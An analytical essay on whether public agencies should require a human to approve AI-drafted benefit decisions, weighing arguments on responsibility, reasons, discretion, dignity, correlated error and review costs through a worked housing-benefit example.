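When a public body wrongs someone, people expect somebody to answer for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from a common view that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to choose between alternatives. Machines that learn while in use weaken both conditions. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible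 for what they do.

Supporters of human approval can use his premises to reach a different conclusion:

1. When the state wrongs someone, some person should be answerable.
2. People are answerable only for what they could know about and control.
3. When an AI decides a case alone, nobody knows about or controls that decision.
4. Therefore a person should decide the case.

A lower error rate makes responsibility gaps rarer but does not close them, so the argument still applies as systems improve. Matthias considered having a human expert check every result and take responsibility for it. He rejected this in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This objection is weaker in a benefit office, which has officials, although the cost of their time is itself an argument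 for automation.

A more serious difficulty is that the approver may take the blame without having had any control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, except that what is protected is the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Yet the accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down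 the reactor.

An official in Rosa's city could end up in the same position. Suppose the AI's summary omits that Rosa's brother's marriage has ended, the official has two and a half minutes for each draft, and Rosa loses 120 a month. An investigator will find the official's name on the decision and the omitted fact in the file. The manager who set the pace of work and the developer who wrote the summarising instructions will be harder to identify.

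Experiments give this worry some support. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judged two-member teams that shared responsibility for a moral failure. They assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human, although the tasks were identical. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend points worth real money to punish people who had acted selfishly after taking advice. They punished those who had followed an AI as much as those who had followed a human, but saw those who had followed the AI as more responsible. Other results are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Awad and colleagues found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both drivers erred, while Franklin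 and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers. An official who signs an AI's draft cannot count on being blamed less because an AI was involved.

The best reply to the responsibility argument is that someone can answer for a decision without having made it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates four things people mean by responsibility. Culpability is deserving blame. Moral accountability is being able to explain one's own reasons to another person. Public accountability is answering to an outside forum, as Busuioc defines it. Active responsibility is taking care in advance to prevent harm. The head of the housing department could explain the system to the city council and repay the missing money without having seen Rosa's file. This would satisfy public accountability even if nobody deserved blame.

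Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges. They add that government agencies often buy their systems from private companies that cannot or will not explain them. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that if the public can question the official but not the developer, it gets answers without substance. The department head's explanation is therefore worth little unless the contract gives the city access to the system's records.

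### Reasons

A city that cuts Rosa's benefit owes her its actual reasons, which may differ from other reasons that would have justified the same cut. If an AI writes a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, the city cannot give her those reasons. So, the argument goes, the AI should not make the decision. Greater accuracy would not answer this argument, because a correct award can still come with a false explanation. Better methods of tracing how a model reaches its answers would answer it.

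Matthias explains that older expert systems store their knowledge as explicit rules that a person can inspect and correct. A neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples, stores what it learns in the strengths of its many connections, so people can only infer what it has learned from how it behaves. Language models are neural networks, so a list of steps that one writes in Rosa's letter does not prove that those steps produced the figure.

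In the United States, the argument about reasons now concerns how federal agencies make rules. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments and explains its final choice. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use generative AI to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses an AI agent to sort comments and detect their sentiment. The Trump administration wants agencies to adopt AI faster to improve efficiency. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decision-making and people generally cannot tell how current AI systems reach their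 conclusions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar concerns about whether agencies can explain and defend their decisions.

When an AI tool sorts public comments, officials can still decide what the rule should be and write their own reasons, but they may never see something they ought to have considered. Suppose 10,000 people send the same form letter against a rule, and one engineer sends a calculation showing that the rule cannot work. A tool that records only support or opposition would count 10,001 objections. The agency could then explain its decision honestly and still leave out the most important objection.

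A different problem with approval is that the person who signs may adopt reasons he or she did not work out. AUSPUBLAW discusses a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to use an AI tool to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool reads hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee who agrees signs the decision. One who disagrees revises it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy, which gives referees a reason to agree. The transcript of an hour-long hearing runs to roughly 9,000 words and takes more than half an hour to read, so a referee who finishes in five minutes has probably not read it. The reasons published under the referee's name would mostly come from the tool.

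In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that the demand for reasons justifies a human decision. He observes that governments do many things without giving reasons, from police street stops to the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. Human minds are opaque too. The designers of a system also have reasons for their choices, although they did that reasoning long before the individual case.

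His reply works well for the calculation of Rosa's award, because she can check the figure of 380 against the rule and the facts, however the software produced it. It works less well for the waiver, where the law allows more than one outcome. "The stay is not short" would be an acceptable reason for refusing, but the software might have learned from old decisions to refuse people with foreign surnames. Rosa could not discover this by checking the stated reason, which would look lawful either way.

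### Discretion and mercy

The argument from discretion begins with the limits of legislation:

1. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so they give officials the power to depart from the usual outcome.
2. Software applies criteria that somebody fixed before the case arose.
3. So software cannot exercise this power in a case that nobody foresaw.
4. Therefore an official should look at the case.

Dutch traffic fines show what can go wrong when decisions are automated. Before 1990, as Bovens and Zouridis recount, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if there was convincing evidence that a road sign had been missing. Under the automated system that followed, the law did not allow this and the agency had no means of doing it. Bovens and Zouridis call this "digital rigidity" and regard it as a new kind of arbitrariness, because the law is applied without regard to facts that make a case different.

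The claim that software applies only fixed criteria was true of the decision trees it was made about. A current language model can read a letter about a brother's failed marriage and draft a waiver without a rule written for that situation. To that extent, the argument is now provisional. But the question of who has the authority to choose between lawful outcomes is permanent. In the shadow-running example, the AI and the officials disagreed in 30 cases where both answers were lawful. Improving the AI's accuracy would not settle those cases, since neither answer was an error.

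Someone always has to decide what vague terms mean, and in a system-level bureaucracy the designers do. The designers of the Dutch student grants system, for instance, adopted an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. In Rosa's city, a developer might spend a minute writing an instruction to treat any stay of more than six weeks as permanent. That would settle the question for every claimant, probably without any councillor hearing about it.

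Officials can also use discretion badly. The head of the Dutch grants department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Huq describes what happened after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, which gave judges more freedom. Differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on computers and front-line officials, suggests that the shift to digital systems strengthens ethical and democratic values but weakens professional and relational ones. That trade-off seems better for parking fines than for child protection.

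Having an official review a computer's proposal does not necessarily preserve discretion. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions were of higher legal quality when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that a bureaucracy of officials working at screens may be worse than both traditional casework and full automation, the other two arrangements they describe.

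Mercy is a narrower case, in which an official spares someone a consequence that the law permits. Huq considers it a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a person with no right to the outcome may still have a right to have the request considered. Bovens and Zouridis note that under Dutch law an official must ask in every case whether to apply the agency's policy rules. If Rosa's city had the same duty, she would have a right to a decision about whether to waive the reduction, though not to the 500 a month itself.

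Leaving this to appeals would fail most people in her position. Suppose 100 of the city's 20,000 claims a year involve a temporary guest, and the AI reduces all 100 awards. If one claimant in ten objects, the other 90 households lose 120 a month without anyone considering a waiver.

### Dignity and being heard

According to the argument from dignity, the state should treat each person as someone whose own account matters. On this view, that requires a listener who can understand the account and respond to it, and a machine is not such a listener. Solove and Matsumi (2023) make a related argument in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that the flaws of human decision-makers are not enough to justify replacing them.

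Huq does not accept dignity as an argument for human decisions until someone defines it, and cites a survey that found the US Supreme Court using the word in five senses. He then tests several more specific interests, including personal involvement and respect. Criminal defendants usually speak through lawyers, and those who represent themselves must follow strict rules, so the law seems to place limited value on taking part in person. A human decision also does not guarantee respect, because a claimant must describe her personal problems to a powerful stranger, and a hurried official may be rude, prejudiced or take a dislike to her. Huq thinks people on welfare, who often face stigma, might find an impersonal system less humiliating.

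He also suggests that wanting a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which today's children may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise expects that people may eventually call for AI to make decisions. If so, the argument from dignity could weaken as customs change, even though more accurate AI would not weaken it.

Letting people speak also has a practical benefit, because they know things that are not in their files. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq replies that a policy has to work for everyone who would use it. Some people whose refusals were correct will appeal too, perhaps with false information, and reviewers will not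 always be able to tell. People with more money or education may also be more likely to appeal.

An invented example shows when his objection succeeds. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and an official reviews every refusal and corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes. If the official also wrongly reverses 5% of the 950 correct refusals, that adds about 48 new errors to the 10 left uncorrected, and the total rises from 50 to about 58. If the official wrongly reverses only 2%, the total falls to 29. Review increases the number of errors when the official wrongly reverses more than about 4.2% of the correct refusals.

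Some errors do more harm than others, but this calculation weights them equally. A family may lose its home because of a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful award costs the city some money. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful award, the review is clearly worthwhile even at 5%, because it reduces the harm from 250 units to about 98.

Huq's evidence that human review generally increases errors comes largely from criminal justice, where probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made it less accurate. This is weaker evidence about benefits decisions, because a probation officer is predicting someone else's behaviour, while Rosa can tell a reviewer where her brother sleeps and why. But she could also tell a language model, which Huq, writing about predictive software in 2020, had little reason to consider. The practical case for a human listener is therefore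 becoming provisional. The remaining argument depends on whether people feel that telling a machine is different from being heard, and whether they are right.

An official's approval of the draft does little by itself for Rosa's dignity, because the official may never speak to her. A telephone call before the decision or a hearing afterwards would do more. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside general regulation of the systems.

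### Concentrated power

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people affected can take part in the procedures and understand them, however good the results. Algorithms can make the procedures too obscure for this, so a government may lose legitimacy even as its decisions improve.

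Another argument about power is that replacing officials with software that does whatever its operators specify removes a check on the people at the top. An unjust policy normally needs the cooperation of many people, and any of them may refuse, delay, tell a journalist or testify later.

Suppose a government orders cities to stop housing benefit for the families of protesters. The order has to pass through hundreds of people if officials decide the claims, but if an AI decides them, a few people with access to its settings could carry it out overnight. Greater accuracy would make this more dangerous because the system would miss fewer of the families, so this argument for keeping a human decision gets stronger as the technology improves.

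Huq considers the argument that requiring a person to take part makes it more expensive for the state to use its power, so the state uses it less. He says there might be an obligation to keep a human role in the use of armed drones if this prevented a rapid increase in their use without seriously harming a war effort. In a benefit office, the same requirement can do harm by delaying money people need for rent. The argument therefore supports human decisions about detention, eviction and penalties much better than human decisions about awards.

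Officials are an unreliable check. They have often carried out unjust orders, and those who can refuse such orders can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. Huq adds that giving scattered individuals a right to a human decision would not correct a large imbalance of power, and he would rather break up concentrated power directly. For example, a country could require a separate body to approve any change to a benefit system's rules and keep a change log that the government cannot alter. Training the AI to refuse unlawful orders might also help, but it would give part of the veto to the company that trains the model, which voters cannot remove.

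### Correlated error

Two systems can make the same number of mistakes on average and still carry very different risks. Suppose 1,000 similar claims depend on the meaning of one rule. If a different official decides each claim, and each independently has a 2.5% chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of wrong decisions is 25, and the actual number will nearly always be between 10 and 40. If one AI decides all the claims and has a 2.5% chance of misreading the rule, the expected number is again 25, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

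If each of N claims has an error probability of p, the variance in the number of errors is N × p × (1 − p) when the errors are independent and N² × p × (1 − p) when they all occur together. The second is N times the first, so here, with N = 1,000, the shared fault makes the variance 1,000 times as large.

One argument is that a single AI deciding every case creates a risk of large, simultaneous failures, that a variety of human decision-makers reduces this risk, and that public bodies should avoid such failures even if that means somewhat more errors overall. A city can easily repay 25 tenants, but 1,000 wrongful refusals in the same month could overwhelm its appeals office and homeless shelters. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used one unlawful method to calculate debts for hundreds of thousands of people, is a well-known example. The risk extends beyond one agency if many cities buy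 the same model. This argument is closer to provisional than the others because it would no longer apply if the AI made no errors at all, but it would still apply if the AI were merely more accurate than officials.

Officials, like software, make correlated errors, because they attend the same training and follow the same circulars. A shared fault is also easier to notice than scattered ones. If one wronged claimant in twenty appeals, 1,000 identical mistakes lead to about 50 similar appeals, while 25 scattered mistakes lead to one or two. The city can then correct the software and reopen all the cases at once, if it has kept the records and someone compares the appeals. If staff settle each appeal on its own, the other 950 people get nothing.

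Human approval stops errors from being correlated only if the approvers have independent information. Officials who all read the same faulty summary are likely to make the same mistake. But even if they catch only one error in five, they will correct 200 of the 1,000 wrong decisions, and the repeated corrections should alert someone to the fault.

A careful audit can often give the same warning for less work. By the 3/n formula, a random sample of 60 decisions will very probably catch a fault that affects 5% of decisions. A fault that affects 0.5%, as with Rosa's temporary guest, needs a sample of about 600. To find faults that affect small groups, an agency would do better to choose unusual cases deliberately.

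### Approval, appeal, audit and political control

These arguments support different kinds of human involvement, and only some of them call for a person to approve every case.

| Argument | Effect of greater accuracy | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI still makes too many errors | Ends the argument | Approval until tests show that the AI does better alone |
| Responsibility | Makes gaps rarer | A named person who authorises the system, answers for it and can compensate people; a real human decision where culpability matters |
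| Reasons | Little | Rules that claimants can check; a human decision where several outcomes are lawful |
| Discretion and mercy | Little | An official's judgement in every case that might justify an exception |
| Dignity and being heard | Little | A conversation before the decision or a human appeal after it |
| Concentrated power | May strengthen the argument | Human decisions on coercive measures; political control of the system's rules |
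| Correlated error | Weakens the argument | Audits, comparison of appeals and the power to reopen cases |

The clearest reason for an official to approve each case is discretion, because people who don't know that an exception exists will not appeal. Even then, the official need not see every claim. Rosa's city could let the AI settle claims from people who live alone and send every claim with a second adult to an official. The official would have to consider the waiver before seeing a proposed award, or the approval could easily become a formality. The city would also need to check a sample of the claims the AI settled, because the AI would not refer a claim if the second adult was missing from the register.

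The arguments about responsibility and concentrated power support requiring human approval mainly where the state can do grave harm, such as by detaining someone or removing a child from a family. For a housing award, it may be enough that a department head answers for the system and a court can order repayment. An official who approves a grave measure needs the time and authority to refuse it. Otherwise, the official becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

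Approval does not give the public control over the software designers' choices. Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliaments examine how software will translate a law before an agency uses the software, and that agencies publish their decision trees so that citizens can challenge them. They also recommend hardship clauses, citizen panels and a guarantee that staff will assess a person's situation on request. In the Dutch cases, politicians approved the budgets and regulatory changes, but there was never an explicit debate about whether to automate. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists similarly complains that too many American state leaders go straight to how to use AI without first deciding whether to use it.

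## Arguments for full automation

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that AI should be compared with the officials an agency really employs. Many objections to automated decisions instead compare it with an ideal official who reads every file and never tires. Human decision-making is also complex, hard to inspect and prone to bias. Coglianese and Lai regard an agency's procedures as algorithms that people carry out, so they would choose between people and AI by which kind of algorithm works better.

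In the shadow-running example, the officials in Rosa's city made more errors than the AI. If the city requires the AI to be nearly perfect before it may act alone, the city will keep using the less accurate procedure, and the extra errors will harm claimants.

In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a Regulatory Review essay based on the article, Coglianese and Lai list the weaknesses of human decision-makers, such as fatigue, memory failures, racial and gender bias, and a working memory that can handle only a few variables at a time. They add the failures of groups, citing the Bay of Pigs and the Challenger disaster. This part of their argument is weaker, because those were unusual decisions by senior people that have little in common with a housing claim, and because an agency prone to groupthink will bring the same groupthink to choosing, buying and configuring its software.

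They recommend automating a decision only if the agency can state precisely what a good decision is and has relevant, up-to-date data. The agency should then validate the system against its existing process, and plan for accountability and public participation. Rosa's city can define a good decision when it calculates an award from her income, but it can't easily do so for the waiver, because two officials who disagree about a two-month stay may both be acting lawfully.

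Calo and Citron raise a different objection in *The Automated Administrative State*. Legislatures give agencies wide powers because agencies are supposed to have expertise and adapt quickly to new conditions, so an agency that hands its judgement to software weakens the justification for those powers, even if its error rate falls. Coglianese himself concedes in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, as summarised by The Living Library, that an automated state might be smarter and more accountable but less empathic, though he warns against overstating how much empathy bureaucracies show now.

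### Inconsistency between officials

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical. Two food inspectors may rate indistinguishable restaurants differently, and the same inspector may be stricter in the morning than in the afternoon. The book cites a 1977 survey in which William Austin and Thomas Williams asked 47 judges to sentence the same offenders (quoted in a review by Econlib). For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from thirty days in prison to five years.

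Suppose 60% of the officials in Rosa's city would waive the reduction for a two-month stay and 40% would not. Whether Rosa gets 500 or 380 then depends on which official handles her file. Two claimants with the same circumstances would have a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of receiving different awards. Checking decisions one at a time would never reveal this inconsistency, because each award is lawful.

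A "noise audit" can reveal how much officials differ when they decide the same case. In an interview with Issues in Science and Technology (2022), Kahneman describes running one at an insurance company, where he gave many underwriters the same cases and asked each to set a premium. A city could do the same by giving fifty old claims to a dozen officials.

Statisticians often combine noise with bias, the average error, in one measure:

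mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the decisions. If officials award the right amount on average but with a standard deviation of 60 a month, their mean squared error is 3,600. If software underpays everyone by exactly 40 a month, its mean squared error is 1,600. The software is better by this measure, and it treats similar cases the same way. But it underpays every claimant, while the officials' errors cancel out in the city's budget. Consistency is therefore valuable mainly when the amounts awarded are close to correct.

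Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms eliminate noise and can avoid the mental shortcuts that bias human judgment, though he accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination if their data reflect it. His main evidence, which he also discusses in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), is a study by Kleinberg and colleagues of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If the strictest judges chose whom to jail as the algorithm would, they could jail as many people as they do now and increase the reduction in crime by 75.8%, or keep the current reduction in crime and jail only 48.2% as many people. Sunstein attributes much of the difference to judges giving too much weight to the current charge.

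This is strong evidence that software can predict better than experienced professionals. But the figures depend partly on estimates, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Bail also suits an algorithm unusually well because a released defendant either commits a crime or doesn't, whereas no later event will show whether an official should have shown Rosa leniency.

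Current AI also may not eliminate noise. A fixed formula gives the same answer every time, but a language model may answer differently if someone reorders the documents or rewords the claimant's letter. The city can test for this by submitting the same file several times.

Agencies can reduce noise in other ways too. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* presents "decision hygiene", a set of habits that prevent errors without anyone knowing which errors they prevented, much as hand-washing prevents infections. For example, averaging two independent assessments reduces the standard deviation by about 30%, though it doubles the work. An AI in the proposing stage can also make decisions more consistent, since every official starts from the same draft. Noise is therefore a clearer argument for using AI than for removing the official.

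### Delay and unclaimed benefits

A correct decision that arrives late can do more harm than a slightly wrong one made immediately. If Rosa is entitled to 500 a month and waits three months for a decision, she is 1,500 short when her rent is due. If the AI immediately awards her 380 a month, she is 360 short over the same period and can use that time to ask for the waiver. Error rates that ignore waiting time make the slow office look better than it is.

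A small staff shortage can cause long waits. If the city receives 20,000 claims a year and can decide 19,000, then after two years 2,000 households are waiting and a new claimant faces a wait of more than five weeks. Coglianese and Lai report that in early 2022 the US Internal Revenue Service estimated it had a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns from the previous year, and was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to work through them. With software, an agency can handle a surge like this without recruiting anyone.

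But approval causes only some of the delay. A claim may wait three weeks for a landlord's letter, and an AI that acts alone would have to wait for it too. The city could also pay a provisional award immediately and have an official check it within a month, although it would then have to recover some overpayments from people who had spent the money. Delay is a better argument for automating awards than refusals, because a fast refusal helps a claimant much less than a fast award, especially if the refusal is wrong.

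Some people never apply for a benefit because they do not know about it or find the form too difficult. An AI with access to tax and address registers could identify them and pay them without a claim. Suppose 5,000 households in Rosa's city qualify for housing benefit and have not applied. The present system pays them nothing, so all 5,000 receive the wrong amount. If the AI paid all of them automatically and got 5% of the awards wrong, 4,750 households would receive the right amount.

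Paying benefits automatically to people who have not claimed them is perhaps the most attractive use of full automation, but it has risks. The registers will lack facts that a claim form would have collected, and a family that never requested money may later have to repay some of it. The city could instead send each household a completed claim to confirm, so that the claimant approves it. That would correct many errors, though some people will ignore the letter as they ignored the benefit. Officials could also check the awards themselves. At ten minutes each, 5,000 awards would take about 830 hours, or half an official's working year. The city needs software to find people who have not claimed, but it can still have a person approve each payment.

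### Too few people to review

Some officials now argue that agencies cannot staff a human in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in October 2026 that keeping one was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

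Rojas attached the condition that agents have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He said they should run without a person only if the agency has a very good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and has a strong "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency should also monitor the networks and tools continuously. He also wants national rules for AI, and gave railroads and nuclear energy as examples of good regulation.

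Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He favours keeping humans in the loop and thinks AI could make existing security defences meaningless. He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, because whoever hands over the gun is still responsible for what happens.

Both men work in information technology, and Rojas's conditions are about security. These conditions would limit the damage from a compromised agent, but they would not detect an agent that misreads a tenancy agreement while acting within its permissions. His statement is good evidence that budget cuts are putting pressure on human review, but weak evidence about whether software should decide who receives a benefit.

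A shortage of reviewers also leaves more than two options. If Rosa's city can afford only half of one official's time, it could review every draft for less than two and a half minutes, review a quarter of the drafts for the full ten minutes, or drop review altogether. Reviewing a quarter may be much better than the other two options if the city can tell which drafts to choose.

### Oversight that excuses a bad system

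A reviewer who catches few errors may also make it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment. His argument runs as follows:

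1. The policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the individual decisions.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform this oversight.
3. So the condition gives the public little protection.
4. Because the condition appears to give protection, agencies adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have to defend or abandon, and the blame for mistakes falls on the people at the bottom.

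Suppose a vendor offers Rosa's city an AI that gets 10% of claims wrong. No council would let it decide claims alone, but this one agrees to buy it when the vendor promises that an official will approve every decision. If the officials catch 40% of the errors, 6% of claims still go wrong, or 1,200 a year. Before the city had the AI, the officials made mistakes in about 2.5% of claims, or 500 a year. The city has more than doubled its errors by buying a system it would have rejected without the promise of review.

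Supporters of automation sometimes argue that officials should be removed from decisions because their oversight fails. Green rejects this conclusion. He writes that governments should neither abandon human oversight and rely on autonomous judgments nor ban algorithms altogether. He wants institutions to justify the system before anyone uses it.

Under one two-stage proposal, an agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm belongs in a high-stakes decision, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the task or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight. The agency must then publish its justification, and cannot use the algorithm until the public has reviewed it and a democratic process has approved it.

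This would have stopped the sale in the example, since the vendor could not have shown that officials did better with the AI than without it. It would help less with a system that tests well but gets worse as its cases change, unless the agency had to renew the approval. Councillors can also approve a bad system, particularly if they rely on the vendor to explain it. Even so, Green's critique counts against automation at least as much as against approval, because a system too unreliable for people to supervise should not run unsupervised either.

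### When review is worth its cost

Sunstein recommends ordinary benefit-cost tests for deciding where governments should use algorithms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). A simple test of this kind can compare reviewing the AI's decisions with letting them take effect. It needs six quantities:

- p is the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong.
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
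- L is the loss averted by each correction.
- c is the cost of reviewing one case.
- f is the false-override rate, the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly changes.
- M is the loss from each false override.

On average, reviewing a case averts a loss of p × d × L. It costs c in staff time, and the reviewer's own mistakes cost another (1 − p) × f × M. Review therefore pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

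Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 0.2% of correct proposals. Suppose also that each missed error or wrong change costs $2,000, and each review costs $10, for fifteen minutes of an official's time at $40 an hour.

| The AI's error rate | Loss averted per case | Cost of review per case | Net result per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40.00 | $13.80 | Gains about $26 |
| 2% | $16.00 | $13.92 | Gains about $2 |
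| 0.5% | $4.00 | $13.98 | Loses about $10 |

The same officials, working just as carefully, go from useful to wasteful as the AI improves. Solving the inequality for p gives the error rate at which review breaks even:

p = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M) = 14 / 804 ≈ 1.7%

This is the best economic argument for full automation, and it depends heavily on d, the share of errors that officials catch. At an error rate of 2%, review is no longer worth its cost if d falls from 40% to below about 35%. Controlled experiments can measure d, and an agency can measure it in its own office by planting errors.

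The result also changes if a mistake does far more harm. Suppose a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction that costs the family and the city $20,000, and everything else stays the same. Review then has a net benefit of about $26 a case even when the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and it breaks even at an error rate of about 0.17%. The AI's error rate would have to be roughly one-tenth as high as before to justify letting it act alone.

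But in some work a false override is just as harmful as an error by the AI. A social worker who wrongly overrules a correct warning may leave a child in danger. If L and M are both very large, the $10 hardly matters, and the break-even error rate approaches f / (d + f), which here is about 0.5%. When the stakes are this high, an agency should find out whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, rather than remove them to save on staff costs.

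Correlated errors have a different effect on the calculation. Suppose the AI's average error rate is still 0.5%, but it now comes from a 0.5% chance that the AI misreads a rule and gets all 20,000 of the city's claims wrong. The expected annual loss is still $200,000. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that ten reviewers in a row miss it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Once one of them notices, the city can correct the software and protect all the remaining claimants. Reviewing 500 claims spread over the year would cost about $7,000 and avert nearly all of the expected loss, whereas reviewing all 20,000 would cost about $280,000.

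A small sample works this well only if the fault affects nearly everyone and the reviewers look at the original documents.

### Reviewing only the risky cases

The model so far assigns every case the same chance of being wrong, which is rarely realistic. In Rosa's city, suppose 2,000 claims involve a second adult and the AI gets 4.1% of them wrong. It gets only 0.1% of the other 18,000 wrong. The overall error rate is 0.5%, at which reviewing everything loses money. With the same costs as before, the city's options compare as follows:

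| What officials review | Cases reviewed | Net annual result, compared with no review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Only claims with a second adult | 2,000 | Gains about $38,000 |
| Everything | 20,000 | Loses about $200,000 |

Selective review does better here than either full automation or reviewing every claim. This can hold even when reviewing every claim would be worth the cost. If all the error rates were four times as high, reviewing every claim would gain about $42,000 a year, but reviewing only the claims with a second adult would gain about $236,000.

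The hard part is finding the risky cases, so the city needs a way to choose them that does not depend entirely on the system under review.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates targeted review for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, a 2025 federal law makes states pay part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of the money they issue. The penalty starts at 5% of the state's benefit spending, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars. States therefore want experienced staff to check cases before paying benefits, but they don't have enough staff to check every detail.

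Chohlas-Wood uses a simulation to compare three ways of choosing which decisions to check. People make the original decisions, and the AI only helps other people find mistakes in them.

- In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, using features such as income and household size. The reviewer then has to search each case for an error that may not exist.
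- In AI-based review, a language model reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. It can't find income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.
- In combined review, staff check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the riskiest cases that have no flags.

The simulation uses real errors from federal quality-control records, with records from 2022 and 2023 for training the risk model and records from 2024 for testing all three methods. Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 started at or above the 6% threshold. Combined review brought 26 of them below it, risk-based review 25, and AI-based review 19. In the 25 that both combined and risk-based review brought below the threshold, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review.

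The best method varied by state. In California, AI flags alone quickly reached the target, while risk-based review needed about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, the AI ran out of errors it could detect while the state was still above 6%. The District of Columbia narrowly missed the target under combined review, which removed 55% of the money in error instead of the required 57%.

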